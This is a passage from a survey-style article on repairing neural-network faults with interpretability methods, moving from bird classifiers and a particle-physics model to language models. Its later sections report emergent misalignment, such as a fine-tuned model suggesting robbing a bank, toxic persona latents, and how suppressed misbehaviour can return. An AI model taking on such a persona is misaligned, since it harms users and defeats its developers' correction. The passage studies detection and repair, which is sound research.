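where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the activation is 9.2 for an exact match and 0.7 at a distance of 1. The network takes each prototype's highest activation in the image and adds up these values, with weights, to score each class.

If all photographs of a seabird show water, one of its prototypes may be a patch of water. A person can correct this in the following way:

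1. For each prototype, the system shows the person the training images that activate it most.
2. The person marks a prototype as wrong, and can also mark good ones to keep.
3. The system cuts out the part of the image that activated the prototype.
4. It trains the network further, with a penalty if any prototype of that class resembles a forbidden patch and another if its prototypes stop resembling a patch worth keeping.
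5. The process repeats until the person finds nothing wrong.

In a controlled test with five bird species, the researchers added a coloured square to the training images of three species and left it out of the test images. With one correction per square, the network did as well as one trained on images without squares. An earlier method, in which people mark the irrelevant pixels in each image, did worse, even when all of the roughly 200 training images were marked. With three marked images, it didn't improve on the faulty network.

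This is strong evidence that a correction to a prototype can replace many corrections to images. A person marks the square as wrong once, and the correction applies wherever the square appears. But cleaning the training data worked equally well, and artificial squares would be easy to remove.

Real photographs were harder. The researchers chose five species for which the background misled the network badly, then tested it with the backgrounds shuffled between species. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, though it fell slightly for one species. After the person forbade tree branches for one species, the network began to rely on a chain, which needed another correction. All the prototypes were acceptable after two rounds of corrections.

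To choose these species, Bontempelli and colleagues had already trained networks on bird images with the background removed. Their main results don't include those networks, so it's unclear whether removing the background would have worked better than correcting the prototypes.

They also applied the method to chest x-rays, where classifiers often detect COVID-19 from text and other marks on the image. The F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the repaired model still seems poor. If the score refers to COVID-positive x-rays, calling every x-ray positive would give about 0.51.

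### Can shared concepts prevent the fault?

Training a model to predict concepts may stop it from learning some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues tested this with the TravelingBirds dataset. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so every robin might appear against the sky. In the test images, they reshuffled the backgrounds between species.

| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error with reshuffled backgrounds |
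| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The CBMs did worse on ordinary photographs but much better when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues attribute the second result to species sharing concepts. If 40 species have black wings, the training images show black wings against 40 kinds of background. To predict "black wings" from the background, the network would have to learn all 40, while the wings look similar each time. A standard model has only one kind of background to learn for each species.

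A CBM can still use the shortcut, because all training images of a species have the same concept labels and the same kind of background. A network that recognises the background could predict every concept from it. This may be why the CBMs misidentified almost half the birds. Their concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on ordinary photographs.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to help. A concept such as "lives near water" could easily make the model rely on the background again. The test leaves out the multitask model, which would show whether the concept labels help without a bottleneck. It also doesn't include a standard model trained on birds pasted onto random backgrounds, which would remove the false pattern directly.

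### Removing background cues after training

In the simpler Waterbirds dataset, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, repaired a classifier built on CLIP by switching off concepts that seemed to represent the background. They found these concepts with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE, but its latents are trained to predict the results of computations in their own and later layers. Researchers can therefore trace which concepts influence others and the final answer.

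The researchers traced the important concepts separately for images with water and images with land. They assumed that concepts important for both groups concerned the birds and the rest concerned the background. They then fixed the background concepts at their average values.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 98% | 48% |
| Random concepts | 100% | 22% |
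| SAE | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE, with concepts chosen by hand | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |

The repair raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23 points and lowered it on landbirds on land by 3. Removing random concepts made the fault much worse, so the choice of concepts mattered. Nobody had to read or name the concepts, because the two lists determined which ones to remove.

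Chen and colleagues give results only for birds on land, though. If the edit simply made the model answer "waterbird" more often, accuracy would also rise for waterbirds on land and fall for landbirds on land. Results for landbirds on water would help rule this out.

The comparison also leaves out ordinary retraining. Making the method's two lists requires knowing which training images show water and which show land. That information, together with the bird labels, is enough to build a small training set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. The classifier is a linear layer on top of CLIP, so retraining it on such a set would take little compute.

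*Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives good reason to expect balanced retraining to work well. Without a test against it, the Waterbirds results show only that this edit works better than other edits to concepts. Repair can also combine removing concepts with retraining, as in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025).

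### A fault in a particle-physics model

In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) make a more complete comparison. They repaired OmniLearned, a model trained on more than a billion jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. One of its uses is recognising jets produced by a particle called the W boson.

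Adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum reduced the share of W jets that the model accepted from 80% to 54%, although such a weak particle should hardly change the answer.

The cause was a difference between two of the training datasets. JetClass leaves out neutral particles below a certain energy, while the other dataset includes some of them. The model had learned to associate these low-energy particles with the second dataset. When the researchers added a photon below that energy to a JetClass W jet, the probability that the model assigned to JetClass fell from 99% to 1.5%.

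The researchers traced the problem to three attention heads, components that decide how much weight each particle gets. In the smallest version of OmniLearned, one head gave 57% of its attention to the added photon. They trained an SAE on the input to each head and found a latent for the weak particles. For the main head, this latent was active on all the added particles tested but on only 0.8% of the neutral particles already in JetClass. Single neurons couldn't separate the two groups as cleanly.

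If u is the latent's direction, with length 1, and W is the matrix that the head uses to compare particles, the repair replaces W with

W(I − uuᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The head can then no longer detect differences between particles in the direction u. Doing this for all three heads changes 1,533 parameters, and the SAE isn't needed afterwards.

The researchers compared this edit with fine-tuning and with edits by an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent could inspect the model's weights and make up to 50 queries, but couldn't use ordinary training. They also tried a simple filter that removes the weak neutral particles before the model sees them. These are the results for the smallest version:

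| Repair | Fault remaining | W jets accepted with the extra photon | Response to real physical changes | Parameters changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 54% | 100% | 0 |
| Filter on the input | 1% | 79% | 100% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 6% | 79% | 90% | 63,240 |
| SAE edit | 11% | 78% | 78% | 1,533 |
| AI agent | 5% | 79% | 101% | 10,122 |

None of the repairs changed accuracy on unmodified jets by more than 0.06 percentage points, but accuracy didn't capture their side effects. The SAE edit had the largest side effect, even though it changed fewer parameters than fine-tuning. The researchers measured how strongly the model's outputs responded to realistic changes to the jets, such as raising all the momenta by 5%. For the kind of change that each repair affected most, the response fell to 78% of its original strength after the SAE edit and to 90% after fine-tuning.

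Fine-tuning can do more harm if it updates too much of the model. When the researchers retrained all the shared layers and the classifier, the response to physical changes fell to 42%. The successful version updated only selected parts, and its training objective explicitly protected that response. It used only 10,240 jets, but the researchers didn't test the different approach of retraining on a small balanced set.

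The SAE edit did better than fine-tuning in one test. The researchers trained a new output layer to estimate a jet's mass from the model's internal activations. With the original model, adding the weak photon changed the estimate by 10.6 GeV (the unit physicists use for such masses). The change was 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning and 1.1 GeV after the SAE edit. This suggests that the SAE edit removed more of the problem from the representation that different tasks share.

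This advantage disappeared in the largest version of OmniLearned, where the fault involves more attention heads. In that version, the SAE edit left 58% of the fault, while fine-tuning left 5%. The photon changed the mass estimate by 6.5 GeV after the SAE edit and by 1.8 GeV after fine-tuning. Even in the medium version, the SAE edit left 35% of the fault.

The agent's edits repaired all three versions well, although they varied between runs, and some left the fault in the part of the model that generates jets. The agent usually built a new detector for weak particles in an early layer instead of editing the main head the researchers had identified. It needed to see the answers a correct model should give, which the researchers produced with the filter.

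Knowing the cause of the fault still helped. In another test, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues told the agent where the fault came from and gave it the filter's rule. It found a good repair within ten queries in all three runs, compared with one of three runs when it saw only the correct answers. Anyone who knows the rule could also use the filter itself, which removed more of the fault than the SAE edit without changing anything inside the model.

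## Does suppressing features repair language models?

A simple filter on the input was the best repair for the particle-physics model. Such a filter is harder to write for text, because a language model can infer a person's gender, for example, from many different words. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SHIFT for faults of this kind. A person reads the SAE latents that a text classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to the task.

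### A classifier that confused profession with gender

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender. It used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The repair has five steps:

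1. Train SAEs on several components of each layer of the language model.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each latent were zero, and keep the latents with the largest effects.
3. For each of these, a person looks at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely, then decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
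5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies with those latents still off.

The estimate in step 2 multiplies a latent's activation by the rate at which the loss changes with it. If the activation is 3 and the loss falls by 0.2 per unit of activation, switching the latent off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages this rate over ten points between zero and the actual activation.

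This left 67 latents, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. On this test, a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
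| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used only biased labels. Suppressing the features the person chose worked at least as well as suppressing features chosen using gender labels. Readable units were essential, because the researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons and had to abandon a version of SHIFT that used them.

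But Marks and colleagues had created the gender bias and also judged the latents themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether someone who didn't suspect a gender bias would have made the same choices. The comparison also leaves out the simple alternative of removing names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with a method called CircuitLasso and reports that the method needs fewer latents and much less computing time than SHIFT.

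### Turning the repair into a benchmark

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of SAE tests, includes it under the name spurious correlation removal. A program takes the person's place. It trains a probe to predict gender, finds the n latents that affect this probe most, and switches them off in the biased classifier. The score is

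(accuracy after the repair − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept − accuracy before).

A score of 0 means the repair recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means it recovered all of it. By this formula, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports much lower scores for a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, averaging 0.174 with 10 latents switched off and 0.351 with 500. These scores aren't directly comparable with 0.86, because the model is different and the benchmark edits only one layer. Still, most of the lost accuracy didn't come back, even though the program had gender labels to guide it.

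Chanin also found that the score is a poor measure of an SAE's quality. With 500 latents switched off, the score fell as the SAEs trained for longer. In a test on artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones when the program switched off 10 latents. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so switching off nine more could remove useful information. These results suggest that more accurate units don't necessarily lead to better repairs.

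Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the benchmark. This makes it hard to interpret results such as those in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which uses the benchmark to compare a new way of training SAEs with the standard one. The new method scored higher at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B only when more than about 110 latents were active at a time.

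### Personas that spread bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and named it emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and cars. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

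They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents:

1. They measured each latent on 44 questions before and after the fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activation had risen most on average.
2. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether this made its answers malicious.
3. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
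4. They looked at the texts that activated these ten latents.

Wang and colleagues called the most powerful latent the "toxic persona" latent because it responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. Subtracting these directions from the activations of the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour. They suggest that the original model had already learned to imitate such characters, and that training on bad answers strengthened this tendency because imitating them made those answers more likely.

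The most striking repair in the paper, however, was further training, which didn't use the latents. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour didn't return fully to their original level. Wang and colleagues warn that other forms of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

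The latents were more clearly useful for detecting the problem. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when 5% of the training data was bad. Broad misbehaviour appeared in ordinary tests only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Detection was easier here than in the audits for hidden objectives, though, because the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour and could compare the model with an earlier version.

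In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. They could repair a model by suppressing harmful latents or by strengthening ones that the bad training had weakened. For example, strengthening a latent for claims about being an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. Strengthening one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.3% in a Gemma model. The repairs were less reliable for models trained on bad security advice, and they didn't reduce the number of incoherent answers.

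### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), is meant to prevent the model from learning the unwanted behaviour in the first place. People identify a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method removes that direction by replacing each activation vector h with

h − (h · u)u,

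where u is the direction, with length 1. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training therefore can't improve the model's answers by making more use of that concept.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for this method on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The aim was to let the model learn this without becoming malicious in general. Before fine-tuning, it wrote insecure code in 39.9% of tests.

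| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| With SAE latents removed | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| With principal components removed | 0.5% | 84.8% |

Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and finding them doesn't require an SAE. Removing them prevented almost 90% of the misaligned answers, while removing SAE latents prevented only 40%. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

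### Answers that switch language

A model that answers in English sometimes slips into Chinese for a few words. *Qwen-Scope* tried to reduce this by changing the training loss. It first looked for SAE latents that were much more active on text in one language than on text in others. The Chinese latent became more active over several tokens before a model switched to Chinese. Reducing its activity just before the switch made switching less common, while reducing the activity of a latent for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

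Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, fₛ − α).

The sum covers the latents s for the unwanted language. fₛ is a latent's value before the SAE sets small values to zero, α is its typical value on text in the language the model should be using, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the Chinese latent is typically −2 on English text, a value of −0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum and a value of −3 adds nothing. If the limit were zero instead of α, neither value would add anything, and the method would miss the early rise.

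The comparison includes a different penalty and reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The table shows the share of answers with unwanted Chinese or Korean text, for the larger of two training sets.

| Training | Chinese, 1.7B model | Chinese, 8B model | Korean, 1.7B model | Korean, 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81% | 0.96% | 0.36% | 0.43% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66% | 0.70% | 0.34% | 0.22% |
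| With the other penalty | 0.53% | 0.70% | 0.06% | 0.23% |
| With the SAE penalty | 0.22% | 0.66% | 0.00% | 0.07% |

The SAE penalty worked very well in the smaller model. In the larger one, it greatly reduced switches to Korean but was barely better than the two alternatives at reducing switches to Chinese. With the smaller training set, reinforcement learning was slightly better than the SAE penalty at preventing switches to Russian in the 8B model.

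The SAE penalty had mixed effects on other abilities. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it changed scores on seven benchmarks by between −2.1 and +0.9 points in the 1.7B model and between −2.9 and +2.4 points in the 8B model. The other penalty lowered the 8B model's score on one benchmark by almost 8 points, so the SAE penalty may have been the safer of the two.

The experiment doesn't show that an SAE was necessary. The researchers chose the latents by comparing text in different languages, and they could have used the same text to find a direction for each language without an SAE. A program could also block Chinese, Russian and Korean characters while the model writes an English answer, since those languages use different scripts from English.

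### Answers that never stop repeating

*Qwen-Scope* also describes a repair for answers that repeat the same passage endlessly. To find the latents involved, the researchers compared activations at the first and last occurrences of a repeated token. Suppressing these latents made repetition less common, and strengthening them made normal answers repetitive.

But the same latents were active when the model had a good reason to repeat something, such as a user asking it to quote a question. Penalising them could have damaged this ability, so the researchers used them to produce bad examples instead. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score better. The researchers strengthened the repetition latents during one of these answers to make it repetitive, because such answers are otherwise too rare for the model to learn much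 from them.

Repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested. Compared with the models before reinforcement learning, scores rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points on a multilingual maths test and fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points on an instruction-following test. The researchers didn't compare their method with a simpler one that needs no SAE, in which a program makes an answer repetitive by copying one of its sentences over and over. The model might learn less from such artificial answers than from its own.

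### Finding a behaviour doesn't show how to change it

These repairs assume that the place where a behaviour shows up inside a model is a good place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by editing facts that a language model had learned. They found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored didn't predict which layer was best to edit.

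Vetter and colleagues found something similar for personas. In the Qwen model and one of the Gemma models, suppressing the latent that was best at making a well-behaved model misbehave didn't reliably repair a misaligned one. They think suppression works best when the latent matches the mechanism that caused the misbehaviour in that model. How much bad training had raised a latent's activation also didn't predict how strongly the latent affected behaviour.

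SHIFT avoids part of this problem because it selects latents by estimating the effect of switching each one off, which is the same change it makes to repair the classifier. This is a much more direct test than checking where information is present. But switching off 55 latents together could have effects that these separate estimates don't include.

Simpler methods can also change behaviour without an SAE. Chanin cites *AxBench* (2025), in which Wu and colleagues found that SAE latents were worse for steering language models than ordinary prompts or a difference in means. A difference in means is the average activation on texts that show a concept, minus the average on texts that don't. For emergent misalignment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found a single direction without using an SAE. Removing that direction neutralised the bad behaviour across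 several fine-tuned models.

Defenders of SAEs have several replies. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that SAEs are good for steering if people select the right latents. This fits the OpenAI study, which tested the effect of 1,000 latents and kept ten. Computing a difference in means also requires examples with and without the concept, so it can't be used when nobody knows what to look for, which is the case SHIFT is designed for. Wang and colleagues say that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods of studying activations, because the latents immediately suggested what to test.

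These replies support using SAEs to find out what is wrong with a model. Once researchers know that a toxic persona is the problem, they can collect examples of it and remove it with a simpler method.

### Suppressed behaviour can return

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether suppressing a persona eliminates it in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. To find the persona, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Because the answer was identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. A small set of directions captured most of what these differences had in common.

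Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions had almost no effect (27.5%). But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Giving reckless advice may itself be part of the persona, so this may not be a separate side effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method can remove broad misbehaviour while preserving a useful skill.

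Removing the same directions after fine-tuning was much less effective. When Nadaf removed them while the misaligned model was generating answers, 64% of the misbehaviour remained. Another test edited the weights that write information in these directions, then added the persona back in increasing doses. The misbehaviour returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, although it should have needed a larger one if the edit had removed the persona. About 97% of the persona was again within the directions the edit was supposed to clear. A prompt could also bring the tendency back.

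Pushing a model away from a persona can increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which subtracting a persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the subtraction pushes the persona's value below zero, and the model learns to compensate during training. The experiment had only one training run per condition.

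Ordinary retraining may have the same weakness. The OpenAI model retrained on good health advice gave few malicious answers, but it still wrote more insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while retraining on the same subject does more to reverse its cause. A fair comparison would also apply Nadaf's test to retrained models.

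### Removing directions that nobody has named

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method, GRASP, that doesn't need a name or labelled examples for the unwanted concept. If every training example has the same malicious tone, they reason, every example pushes the weights in a similar direction, and these pushes add up. The task itself is more varied, so its effects are spread over many directions. GRASP uses this difference:

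1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. For each weight matrix, find the largest single component of the change, which has the form uvᵀ. The vector v represents what the matrix responds to, and u represents what it writes.
3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, removing this component from each gradient g:

g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The second round can't strengthen the connection between v and u, but it doesn't remove anything the original model had already learned about them. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead blocks the whole concept during training.

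With GRASP, the model gave no misaligned answers on the insecure-code task and wrote insecure code in 92.3% of tests, close to the 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions of concept ablation fine-tuning did worse on both measures. On a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without making the model worse at giving the kind of advice it was trained to give.

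The researchers also tried editing the gradients with a direction based on labelled answers. After one pass through the training data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, but this rose to 3.3% after a second pass. They think the model found other directions for the same persona. With GRASP, misalignment did not return after two or three passes.

Nadaf had found that removing persona directions from the gradients left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6% of answers compared with 26.7% without the edit. This is compatible with GRASP's result, because Nadaf took those directions from the model's activations, while GRASP takes them from the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Blocking directions taken from weight changes, which Nadaf also tried, did reduce the tendency towards misaligned answers. A direction that shows a persona clearly in the activations may therefore be the wrong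 one to block in the weights.

GRASP depends on the unwanted pattern being the strongest and most consistent part of what the model learns. If the task is simple and repetitive, the largest component could belong to the task, and removing it would stop the model from learning that task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component before deciding whether to remove it. Someone would still have to interpret it, which might be easier with an SAE latent that has readable examples.

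The third test used real posts about personal finance from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP limited the rise to 0.397. GRASP's financial advice also scored higher, at 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model had scored 1.69, so not fine-tuning would have been better in this case.
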